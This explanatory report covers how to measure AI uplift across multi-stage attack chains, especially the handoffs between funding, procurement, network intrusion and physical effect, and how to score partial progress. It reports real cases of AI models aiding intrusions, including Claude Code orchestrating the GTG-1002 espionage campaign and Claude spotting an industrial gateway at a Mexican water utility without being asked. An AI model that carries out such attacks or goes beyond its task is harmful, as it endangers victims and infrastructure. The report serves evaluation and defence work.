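# Measuring domain handoffs and integration steps in AI-assisted attack chains

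## Attack chains, uplift and tests of one domain at a time

An attack chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed before an attack causes the harm its planners intend. Security analysts use the term for operations that need several kinds of skill. For example, attackers may have to raise money, buy equipment, get into a computer network and then change how a physical machine behaves. AI systems can now help with many such steps, and developers and governments test how much they help. Most of these tests examine one kind of work at a time. Measuring the difference AI makes to a whole chain, including the transition from one kind of work to the next, is a newer subject, and much of its vocabulary comes from computer security.

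### Two schemes for describing an intrusion

US military doctrine divides the process of attacking a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is called a "kill chain" because a deficiency at any one step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defense company Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea to computer networks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, which divides an intrusion into seven phases. The intruder researches a target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery) and makes it run there (exploitation). The intruder then establishes a lasting foothold (installation) and a channel for controlling the compromised machine from outside (command and control). The last phase is the "actions on objectives", typically the theft of data.

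The scheme is a tool for defenders, who need to block only one phase to stop an attempt. Hutchins and colleagues point out that if intruders acquire a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw that nobody has yet patched, but keep their old tools in the other phases, defenders who recognize those tools can still stop them. The large improvement in one phase is then "fruitless", which is also relevant to AI help. The paper also follows one group of intruders through three attempts in seven months. After the first attempt, the intruders changed how they packaged and delivered their file. This defeated the defenses that had worked at those phases, but another defense held. The phase at which defenders stop an attacker can therefore change as both sides adapt.

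The other scheme in wide use is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behavior that the US nonprofit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the goal of an action, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique as a way of achieving it. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), the version for ordinary business networks, has 14 tactics. They cover preparation (reconnaissance, resource development), getting in and staying in (initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defense evasion, credential access), working inside the network (discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control), and the result (exfiltration, impact). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the organization split defense evasion into "stealth" and "defense impairment" in April 2026, which raised the count to 15. Earlier studies use the 14.

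Kill chain phases come in a fixed order, so analysts who catch an intruder in the fifth phase can assume that the first four succeeded. ATT&CK tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion may skip some of them, so an intruder who has used five of the 14 may be nearly finished or hardly started. ATT&CK therefore seems less suited to scoring progress than to checking which kinds of behavior a set of tests covers.

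Neither scheme covers much outside the network. The kill chain starts with reconnaissance, so it leaves out how the attackers funded the operation. ATT&CK has a separate matrix, with 12 tactics, for industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, notes that this matrix draws on campaigns in which attackers tried to disrupt or destroy physical processes, and that it includes tactics the business version lacks, such as impairing process control. An attack that starts in an office network and ends in an industrial plant therefore spans two ATT&CK matrices.

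### Uplift and the attacker without AI

Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's success, speed or reach, compared with the same attacker without it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, make a similar comparison in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first estimate the baseline risk, in which attackers use little or no AI, and then the marginal risk, which is what AI adds. An uplift study tests for this difference by having people attempt a task with and without the AI system.

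The comparison is needed because attackers sometimes succeed without AI. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed with a model's help and 35 of 100 succeed without it, the model accounts for five successes. A report that gives only the 40 overstates the model's effect, because it includes successes that attackers would have achieved with search engines, textbooks and their own skill. Leaving out the comparison can also understate the effect. A model that answers only half of a tester's questions correctly could still help a novice who would have answered none of them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) therefore recommends that risk assessments measure what attackers can do without AI and compare the model with the tools they already have.

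A "without AI" baseline is hard to define because few people now work without it. Developers have dealt with this by naming a year. OpenAI's threshold for high biological and chemical capability, quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" relative to the tools available in 2021. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The two years between these baselines matter because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A fixed year also keeps the baseline from drifting. If testers always compare a new model with last year's, each step may look small while the gap from an attacker with no AI keeps growing.

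The comparison applies only loosely to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system. Murray and colleagues point out that such scenarios have no baseline without AI. Uplift is a measure for misuse, where a human attacker exists with or without the model.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster or more numerous. The Google DeepMind team judged that the models of early 2025 mostly brought speed and scale. In their tests, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. Models have improved much since then, so the finding is dated, but the distinction still matters for attack chains. An attacker who makes more attempts will complete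 more chains even if the chance of completing each one stays the same, and a test that records only the success rate of single attempts will show no change.

### How testing divides the risks

The rules that shape testing sort risks by subject. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its safety and security chapter. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation, the large-scale or targeted distortion of what people believe and do. For each risk, signatories write scenarios, run evaluations, and estimate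 probability and severity. The evaluation teams also need expertise relevant to the risk they are testing.

Company policies are organized in much the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the European rules, and that document uses the four headings of the Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate sections for the same kinds of weapons, for cyber, for manipulation, and for machine-learning research and misalignment. Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, another for misaligned AI systems and another for automated research. Companies then make decisions by domain as well. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical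 cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It based that judgment on coding and cybersecurity evaluations and on expert assessments.

These policies do cover attack chains within a single risk category. The European definition of weapons risk includes design, development, acquisition, release and use, so it covers a path from purchase to attack. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns a team that could carry the work through from design to deployment, and OpenAI's threshold for high cyber capability mentions the automation of end-to-end operations. The policies are weaker on chains that cross categories. Signatories of the Code must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, but the Code leaves each company to describe how it will do so. The Code lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics of a systemic risk, but this means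 that one risk can trigger others, not that an attacker could use moderate help in two domains to complete a single attack. A company may write a scenario of that sort, but the Code doesn't specifically require it.

Within a heading, most tests are narrower still. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations of cyber risk typically measure specific skills and do not systematically cover all phases of an attack. They often use "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text by breaking a deliberately vulnerable program. Much of the testing concerns exploiting vulnerabilities, and little of it covers reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, though models showed significant potential in those areas. More elaborate tests exist, such as simulated networks and uplift studies with human participants. Murray and colleagues regard uplift studies and red-teaming,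 in which experts try to draw harmful behavior out of a model, as the most comprehensive evidence. But they also consider these methods expensive and the results soon out of date, because the results apply to one model and developers replace models quickly. Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks instead, preferring those with independent, self-contained tasks.

That preference makes sense for scoring. But a self-contained task comes with everything the solver needs, and in a real chain somebody has to produce those things in the step before. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test set shows a similar effect. Its 100 requests for technical help are based on ATT&CK but don't cover the tactics of resource development, initial access and lateral movement. They chose techniques for which they could write a detailed request and check the answer automatically, and some kinds of help are hard to ask about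 outside a concrete attack. How an intruder gets in, for example, depends on the exact target. Ease of marking probably pushes test designers away from the parts of a chain that depend most on earlier steps.

### What isolated scores leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the technology company Cisco, argue that assessing risk requires knowing whether attackers would adopt a capability and how much harm would follow, as well as how a model scores on it. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, yet after the release of ChatGPT, the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that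 had given out free internet domains. If losing free domains cut attacks so sharply, writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, and excellent help with the writing would add little to the whole operation.

The inference is reasonable but not certain, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer other explanations. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. Some may not want polished emails, because clumsy ones filter out all but the most gullible recipients. The figures also count reported attacks, so they could not show whether each attack had become more profitable.

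Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied this reasoning to their own test of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests, and their answers were correct between a third and just over half of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although those numbers alone might suggest a serious threat, because the help sped up known techniques but would not enable a complete novice to carry out an attack. Their rating should not be applied to current models, which are far stronger, but their objection to inferring risk directly from a score does not depend on which models they tested.

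Murray and colleagues at SaferAI argue that company frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for risk, and that analyzing capabilities alone often misses how attackers behave, which targets they choose and the precise path to harm. They cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda on the path to harm, so the two papers are not fully independent on that point. They also argue that a capability below the level of concern on its own may matter in combination with another. This claim is their own, but they present it as a possibility, without a measured case. Together, the papers describe opposite errors. Evaluators may overestimate a model that excels at a step that was never the obstacle, as in the phishing example, or underestimate one that looks harmless in every separate test.

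Testing capabilities one by one is defensible because nobody can reliably predict which capability will become dangerous, and broad tracking gives early warning even when the path to harm is unclear. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this defense and reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The defense justifies running such tests, but it doesn't provide a way to combine their results.

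### The example chain

In an invented case that illustrates the difficulty, a small group wants to interfere with an industrial process. It raises money, buys equipment, uses the equipment to break into the operator's network, and from there changes the physical process. Each of these four stages (funding, procurement, network intrusion and physical effect) requires its own kind of skill. Three handoffs join the stages, and in each one the output of one stage has to become usable as the input of the next. The group may raise money but fail to obtain equipment suited to the intrusion, or get into the network but fail to gain control of a machine. Analysts have studied chains this broad before. Hutchins and colleagues mention earlier work that modeled attacks with improvised explosive devices, from the attackers' funding to the attack itself.

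The intrusion clearly falls under the European Code's heading of cyber offense, and perhaps the physical effect does too. Funding might count as manipulation if the group raised its money by deceiving people on a large scale. Procurement has no separate heading outside the rules on weapons. Separate teams could each test a model on one stage, find a modest improvement over people without AI, and truthfully report little cause for alarm about that stage.

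A model that adds little at each stage might still add much to the whole, because a group has to pass every stage and small improvements in its chances compound. The model might also help mainly at the handoffs, which none of the four teams tested, or give one person a working knowledge of four fields that previously required four people. Conversely, a large improvement at one stage could add little to the whole. A model could turn a poor intruder into an excellent one, but a group that didn't know what to do with the machinery behind the network would still cause no physical harm.

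## What a handoff is and how AI could help with it

A handoff is the passage from one stage of an attack chain to the next. It succeeds when whoever carries out the later stage receives something they can work from, in time to use it. A handoff can fail even when each stage succeeds by its own standard. In the example chain, the purchase may go through and the intruders may be competent, but the handoff still fails if the equipment is wrong for the job.

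### Stages, plans and tool use

A stage produces something new with one kind of skill, whereas a handoff makes an existing product fit its next use. If adapting the equipment takes weeks of engineering, though, an analyst could reasonably call that work a fifth stage with a handoff on either side, which would change the number of handoffs. Evaluators therefore need to settle the list of stages, and what counts as success at each, before they see any results. Otherwise they can reclassify a failed stage as a failed handoff afterward.

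By the same rule, a move from one ATT&CK tactic to another is usually not a handoff. An intruder who steals a password on one computer and uses it to reach a second has gone from credential access to lateral movement (spreading between machines inside a network). But both tactics are part of network intrusion, which is a single stage in the example chain.

Planning comes before there is any output to pass on, so a plan can call for "access to the control system" when nobody has it yet. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them for attack plans, and that three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. A good plan may help an attacker a great deal, but it can't show whether the actual output of one stage would have been usable in the next.

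Orchestration means calling one tool after another and passing the results along. Most of these calls happen within a single stage. An agent that scans a network and feeds the results to a second hacking program has orchestrated two tools, but it has helped with a handoff only if the results are then used in a different kind of work.

### Five jobs at a handoff

A handoff can involve up to five jobs, which people or software may do well or badly independently of each other.

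| Job | How it could fail in the example chain | What would count as AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what the next stage needs | The group buys equipment before anyone has worked out what the intrusion requires | A correct requirement that the earlier stage can act on |
| Converting the output | The intruders collect records that the people working on the physical process can't interpret | The same material in a form that the next stage can use |
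| Checking that it is good enough | The group proceeds with network access that doesn't lead to any machine | Accepting usable outputs and rejecting unusable ones |
| Timing | The plant's operator closes the access before the rest of the group is ready | Keeping the stages in step, so that the input still works when the group needs it |
| Finding or trusting the people who take over | Nobody in the group understands the machinery, and it dares not approach an outsider | Finding, judging or briefing a partner, or making one unnecessary |

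For each job, the comparison is with an attacker who doesn't have AI. If a free program already converts one file format into another, a model that does the same adds nothing.

A stated requirement has to be more specific than a plan, which only identifies the need for equipment. It has to list the properties an item must have for this particular intrusion, so that a buyer who knows nothing about networks can tell whether an item qualifies. In a harmless version of the task, evaluators could give the model's requirement to such a buyer and check whether the purchased item works.

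Talos, Cisco's security research group, analyzed logs and instruction files that attackers had left behind. One attacker's file describes extracting login credentials, converting them, validating them and then copying data. The same attacker had also built programs that used stolen material commercially, for example to send bulk email. Moving from intrusion to making money is a handoff between stages, while the earlier conversion and checking are steps within the intrusion. Talos recovered no conversations with the model in this case, so it is hard to tell how much of the checking the AI did.

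A model checking a stage's outputs can approve unusable ones or reject usable ones, so a score for checking needs two numbers. Suppose a stage produces 100 outputs, of which 40 are usable. A model that approves all 100 keeps every usable one but doesn't help. A model that approves 50, including 38 of the usable ones, raises the usable share from 40% to 76% but loses two usable outputs. Whether that helps the chain depends on how many attempts the attackers can make at the next stage, because with no limit they could try all 100.

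Another Talos case suggests that people may still do the checking after AI has taken over the building. An experienced bulk mailer with weak programming skills had AI build a system to find which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. The system repeatedly produced implausible statistics. When one report showed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, the operator challenged it, knowing what real delivery figures look like. A novice in both fields might have accepted the report and passed a useless list on to the next stage.

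A model that speeds up an intrusion helps with the timing of a handoff only if something would otherwise have expired. Suppose that stolen access lasts a week and the group needs ten days to learn how the machinery works. A model that shortens the learning to five days makes the handoff possible. If the group needed only five days to begin with, shortening the learning to two would not change whether the handoff succeeds.

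Evaluators risk counting help with the fifth job twice. A model that does a missing specialist's work helps with the specialist's stage and also spares the group a search for someone it can trust. Evaluators could count the specialist's work under the stage, and count under the handoff only the searching, vetting and explaining that the group avoids. Operators still need some skill of their own. Talos found that attackers' existing skill largely determined how much they achieved with AI, and that novices tended to end up with limited tools they could not improve.

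### Brokers and lone agents

Some criminals act as brokers, breaking into networks and selling the access to others. A broker may never learn what the buyer does with it, so no single person or group carries out the whole chain. If the scoring follows the attack that causes the harm, the sale belongs to the buyer's procurement stage, with access taking the place of equipment. The handoff is then between that purchase and the buyer's own work, and it involves all five jobs: the buyer has to know what sort of access to ask for, adapt it, test it, use it before the victim notices, and trust a stranger. An AI model that helps the broker break in is therefore helping with a stage, while one that helps the buyer tell good access from bad is helping with the handoff. A study that asks one team to do everything will not observe this route.

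When a single AI agent carries out every stage, no person hands anything over, but the definition still applies because it concerns outputs and inputs. The agent's purchases, for example, still have to suit its intrusion. Only the job of finding people disappears, though the operator now has to trust the agent. Handoffs are also harder to observe. Human teams pass on a file, a password or a briefing that evaluators can inspect, while an agent may carry a result forward without recording it separately. Evaluators can make the agent write out its results at each boundary, but taking notes might improve its performance, so they would need to run some attempts without that requirement.

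Splitting the work among several agents makes handoffs visible again, and messages between agents are easier to log than a single agent's reasoning. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that divided hacking campaigns among more than a dozen specialized agents, with 15 numbered playbooks for different parts of the process. It ran without human action from reconnaissance to a lasting foothold, and Talos concluded that its operators had carried out a series of compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia. This was again all network intrusion, but the same design could extend to other kinds of work.

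### Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts

Records of real misuse show where attackers ask AI for help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify. The team summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, recording 13,873 observed actions across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

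Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's intent is, their technical skill as graded by Claude, other intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35) covers how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for interfaces that allow automation.
- Impact (up to 30) covers the actual or potential consequences.

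Traditional risk formulas multiply factors such as threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Anthropic's method adds them, so an account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and no sign of impact would score 60. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that the company would notice working malware before anyone had used it, and they state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Addition suits an early warning system but not an attack chain, where strength in one stage can't make up for the absence of another.

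Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation, with 574 (69%) seeking help to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

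The low figure for lateral movement does not show that AI is of little use there, because users need that kind of help only after they have got into a network, and the analysis does not report how many did. If the users of 100 of the 832 accounts got in, the 54 accounts counted for lateral movement would be more than half of that group. The data also cover only requests to Claude, so an attacker who used another company's model for part of the work would seem to have attempted a narrower range of tasks than they did.

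### GTG-1002

The highest score, 100, went to GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to existing security-testing tools. The agent ran the tools itself, decided what to examine next, used credentials it had found to reach further systems, and adapted when it encountered unexpected software. People still set the strategic direction, and a person directed the final transfer of stolen data to the attackers' machine. Guru and colleagues suggest that the operator delegated everything except the consequential decisions.

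By the definitions used here, nearly everything the agent did was within one stage. The closest thing to a handoff was the final transfer, when the product of the intrusion passed to whoever would use the intelligence, and a person stepped in at that point. One case can't show whether the attackers needed to involve a person or just preferred to.

The score is limited evidence that orchestration matters, because an account reaches 100 only with full marks in all three parts. GTG-1002 therefore also had the maximum for threat and for impact. According to Anthropic, it had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. An account with the same 30 techniques, no victims and unclear intent would have scored much lower, however well its user had orchestrated the tools. The comparison shows that the number of techniques does not explain the score, but it does not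 separate the effect of orchestration from the effects of threat and impact.

The results are also somewhat circular, because Anthropic designed the score and it awards points for the potential to automate. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement and similar activities carry "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring", so the high average of the 54 accounts may partly result from how the score was designed. The size of this effect is unclear, because the published description of the score's three parts lists no weights for particular techniques. However, accounts that used only the chat interface had much the same risk profile as those that used coding agents, so the points for automation can't have dominated the results. The team also tested one source of circularity by removing technical skill from the score, which left the ranking almost unchanged (a rank correlation of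 0.96). We would learn more about orchestration from a similar test that removed the points for automation.

Outsiders can't easily check the case. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the original disclosure because it contained no technical traces that other defenders could look for. It adds that only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity.

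A list of techniques does not record whether the result of one was useful to the next. Two attackers could have identical lists even if one had a working operation and the other had made 30 disconnected attempts. This part of the argument does not depend on the score.

### From office networks to industrial controls

Moving from an office network to industrial controls is a handoff because breaking into office computers takes general hacking skill, while changing a physical process takes knowledge of the machinery and the systems that run it. An intrusion in Mexico shows how AI can help attackers make this move and how hard it can be to tell where the attack chain failed.

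Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specializes in industrial security, to examine the part about a water utility in Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered items, most of them AI-written scripts. Claude did most of the technical work. OpenAI's GPT models turned the collected data into structured reports in Spanish, which is conversion in the sense above.

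The attack chain worked as far as the utility's office network, which the attacker had entered by January. While surveying that network, Claude found a server linking office systems to industrial ones, recognized what it was and judged it a valuable target. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), nobody had explicitly asked it to look for industrial systems. The attack stopped at the server's login page, where automated attempts to guess the password failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the industrial systems.

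In these records, AI most clearly helped with a handoff when the model recognized the server. It picked out the one result of the office intrusion that an attack on the physical process would need, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew enough about industrial systems to do so alone. The failed login is harder to classify. If success at the intrusion stage means a foothold in the office network, the intrusion succeeded and the handoff failed. If it means access to the industrial side, the intrusion was incomplete, since guessing passwords is ordinary hacking. An evaluator who had not chosen a definition in advance could report either result.

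The case includes no comparison with an attack done without AI, and people did some of the work. According to Check Point Research, records from the wider campaign show that a single operator's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands that AI carried out, or about five per prompt. But Gambit found that the attacker got into several of the victim organizations manually, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Dragos concluded that the AI added speed and made industrial systems easier to notice but provided no new industrial capability.

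Other attackers avoid this handoff because some operators connect industrial controllers directly to the internet. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an August 2026 advisory from five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), warns that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against this widely used family of controllers. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory. The agencies judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and they reported no physical effect. So the attackers had reached the equipment but were still learning what it did. A test that examined only the route through an office network would have missed the AI's contribution.

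Attacks on US water systems that summer did have physical effects. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* reports more than 100 exposed targets that month. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) reports changes in water pressure in some towns and precautionary advice to boil water. She links these attacks to the advisory by the type of device involved. That link is not evidence that AI helped cause the effects, so the attacks can't yet count as completed AI-assisted chains.

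## Scoring attempts that complete only part of a chain

The intruder at the Monterrey water utility got no further than a login page, and many attempts at a long attack chain probably also stop partway. Evaluators can record such an attempt as a failure or give it a partial-chain score, which measures how much of the chain it completed. Partial-chain scoring requires milestones, which are observable intermediate results that earn credit.

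Pass-or-fail scoring gives little information when almost every attempt fails. If a model fails to complete a chain in ten attempts, it may be unable to complete it at all, or it may succeed 5% of the time, since a model with that success rate would fail all ten attempts in about 60% of such tests. The difference matters because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at a 5% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once. Pass-or-fail scores also don't show whether a model stopped at the first obstacle or just before the end.

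### Checkpoints from a known solution

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark of ten capture-the-flag challenges. In preliminary tests, no model took full control of any target machine, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given every model zero. The team, at Delft University of Technology, therefore divided each challenge into checkpoints taken from published solutions. A checkpoint is a result, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold, and the agent earns it whichever tool it uses. The score is the percentage of checkpoints reached.

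The ten models scored between 5% and 35%. The team chose inexpensive models that are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do today. But they do distinguish between models that would have tied on a pass-or-fail test.

Scoring a partly completed chain requires a rater to decide from a long log of commands which checkpoints an agent reached. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two people independently mark each of 60 logs. Agreement between raters averaged 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because a log took a person up to an hour even with practice, the team then had one AI model summarize each log and another mark the summary. The best pair of models reached 0.72 against the human raters, close to the humans' agreement with one another. However, every pair that used Grok 4.1 Fast for the summaries scored below zero.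 A weak summary can omit evidence that the second model needs. Evaluators measuring handoffs would need to check that summaries keep details such as which earlier result the agent used in its later work.

Published solutions also affect what earns credit. If the writer describes the reconnaissance in six sentences and the decisive move in one, the checkpoints may favor reconnaissance. The writer may also describe only one of several workable routes, and an agent that takes another would lose credit for real progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found no such case in the runs they marked by hand, but they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route. Each of their challenges has a single solution path, whereas a chain that runs from funding to physical effect is unlikely to have only one.

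### Weights, furthest points and order

Evaluators can count all milestones equally, weight them, record only the furthest one reached, or give credit only for an unbroken run from the start, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the example chain has ten milestones. An expert needs 11 hours for the third, adapting the purchased equipment to the intrusion, and one hour for each of the others. Attempt A reaches the first six milestones and stops. Attempt B finds a way into the network that doesn't need the equipment, so it skips the third milestone but reaches the others through the ninth.

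| Scoring rule | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Fail |
| Share of milestones | 60% | 80% |
| Share of expert time | 80% | 40% |
| Furthest milestone | 6th | 9th |
| Unbroken run from the start | 60% | 20% |

Attempt B came closer to causing harm, so the share of milestones and the furthest milestone rank the two attempts correctly here. The unbroken run would be the fairer score if B had skipped the third milestone because the evaluators gave it equipment that was already adapted. B's later progress would then show skill at the later stages, but not that B could have reached them unaided.

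Expert time is an appealing weight for milestones because its meaning is obvious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already estimates how long an expert would need for each task in one of its sets of cyber tests. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It uses the times to work out the longest tasks, measured in expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability, but evaluators could use similar estimates to weight milestones.

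AISI warns that human times predict AI performance only roughly, since models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. Time is an especially poor weight for handoffs because an expert may need only a few minutes to recognize which of a hundred stolen files matters to the next stage, while a novice may never manage it. A score weighted by expert time would give that step almost no credit.

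Evaluators could instead weight each milestone by the failure rate among earlier attempts that reached it, so a milestone that stopped 70% of those attempts would count 0.7. This gives more credit for the hard parts, but evaluators can't calculate a weight for a milestone that no attempt has reached, which is likely to be the case for late handoffs in a long chain. They would also need to keep the weights fixed when they test a new model, because otherwise a milestone would lose value as models got better at passing it.

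Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CyberClear*, define credit with and without regard to order. Their benchmark tests analysis, not attack: an AI agent receives defenders' logs and has to reconstruct what the attackers did. Of its 450 cases, 132 have more than one step. Another AI model compares each reconstruction with a reference version. The "Loose" score ignores order. It is the mean of the scores for the individual steps, each between 0 and 1. The "Strict" score counts only the correct steps before the first error:

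- If the agent gets K of N steps right before its first error, the score is K/N. A step that is only partly right ends the count, and so does an invented attack action.
- If all N steps are right, the score is 2N/(2N + U), where U is the number of invented actions added at the end. Adding two to a perfect ten-step reconstruction would give 20/22, or 0.91.

An agent that misses the second of ten steps and gets the other nine right would score 0.9 on Loose and 0.1 on Strict. One that gets the first five right and then stops would score 0.5 on both. Chen and colleagues found smaller differences between the two scores, but a different system ranked first on each. DyLAN, an existing multi-agent system, had the best Loose score, 0.77, and scored 0.62 on Strict. CyberProvenance, the team's own system, had the best Strict score, 0.65, in a run that scored 0.70 on Loose.

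The Strict rule would need changes before evaluators could apply it to attacks. An invented step makes a reconstruction wrong, but an unnecessary action during an attack may only waste time. In a live test, steps usually have to happen in order, because an agent can't use a password it hasn't found. Ordered and unordered scores will therefore mostly agree, except where there is more than one route, evaluators have supplied a missing input, or two pieces of work don't depend on each other. In the example chain, one member of the group could study the machinery while another is still raising money.

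### The AI Security Institute's two ranges

AISI also tests models on "ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to attack over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full network takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

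In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps per run. The three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 17.7 steps, a little over half of the 32-step chain. The overall mean, about two-thirds of the chain, doesn't show this difference between the finished and unfinished runs.

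The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's six-step lead came mostly from its three complete runs, because its other seven averaged less than two steps more than Opus 4.6. This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos Preview because it excludes that model's best runs but none of Opus 4.6's. Still, it suggests that the main change was that Mythos Preview could occasionally get past whatever had stopped earlier models. AISI's chart shades the area between the best and worst runs, but that area could look the same whether one run had finished or nine, so a list of where each run stopped would be more useful.

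AISI then received a later version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If its four incomplete runs on The Last Ones also averaged 17.7 steps, the mean would have risen from 22 to only about 26 while the number of completed runs doubled. With so few runs, a gap in completions at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally capable. The first completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of a change, because the earlier checkpoint could not complete that range.

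Other models soon caught up. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared these closed models with two that anyone can download, which performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder notes, however, that the gap was wider on the ranges than on separate tasks.

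These scores also depend on how much computing time evaluators allow. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that a low score may come from the test setup rather than a lack of ability, and they recommend reporting results over a range of budgets. A step count does not distinguish a run that stopped at step 18 because it ran out of tokens from one that spent half its budget failing at step 19.

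McFadyen and colleagues also report that each model in the cyber tests could find out whether it had completed the task but got no signal about partial progress. Evaluators who score milestones should withhold that signal too, because telling an agent that it has reached a milestone confirms that it is on the right path, and a real attacker would have no such help.

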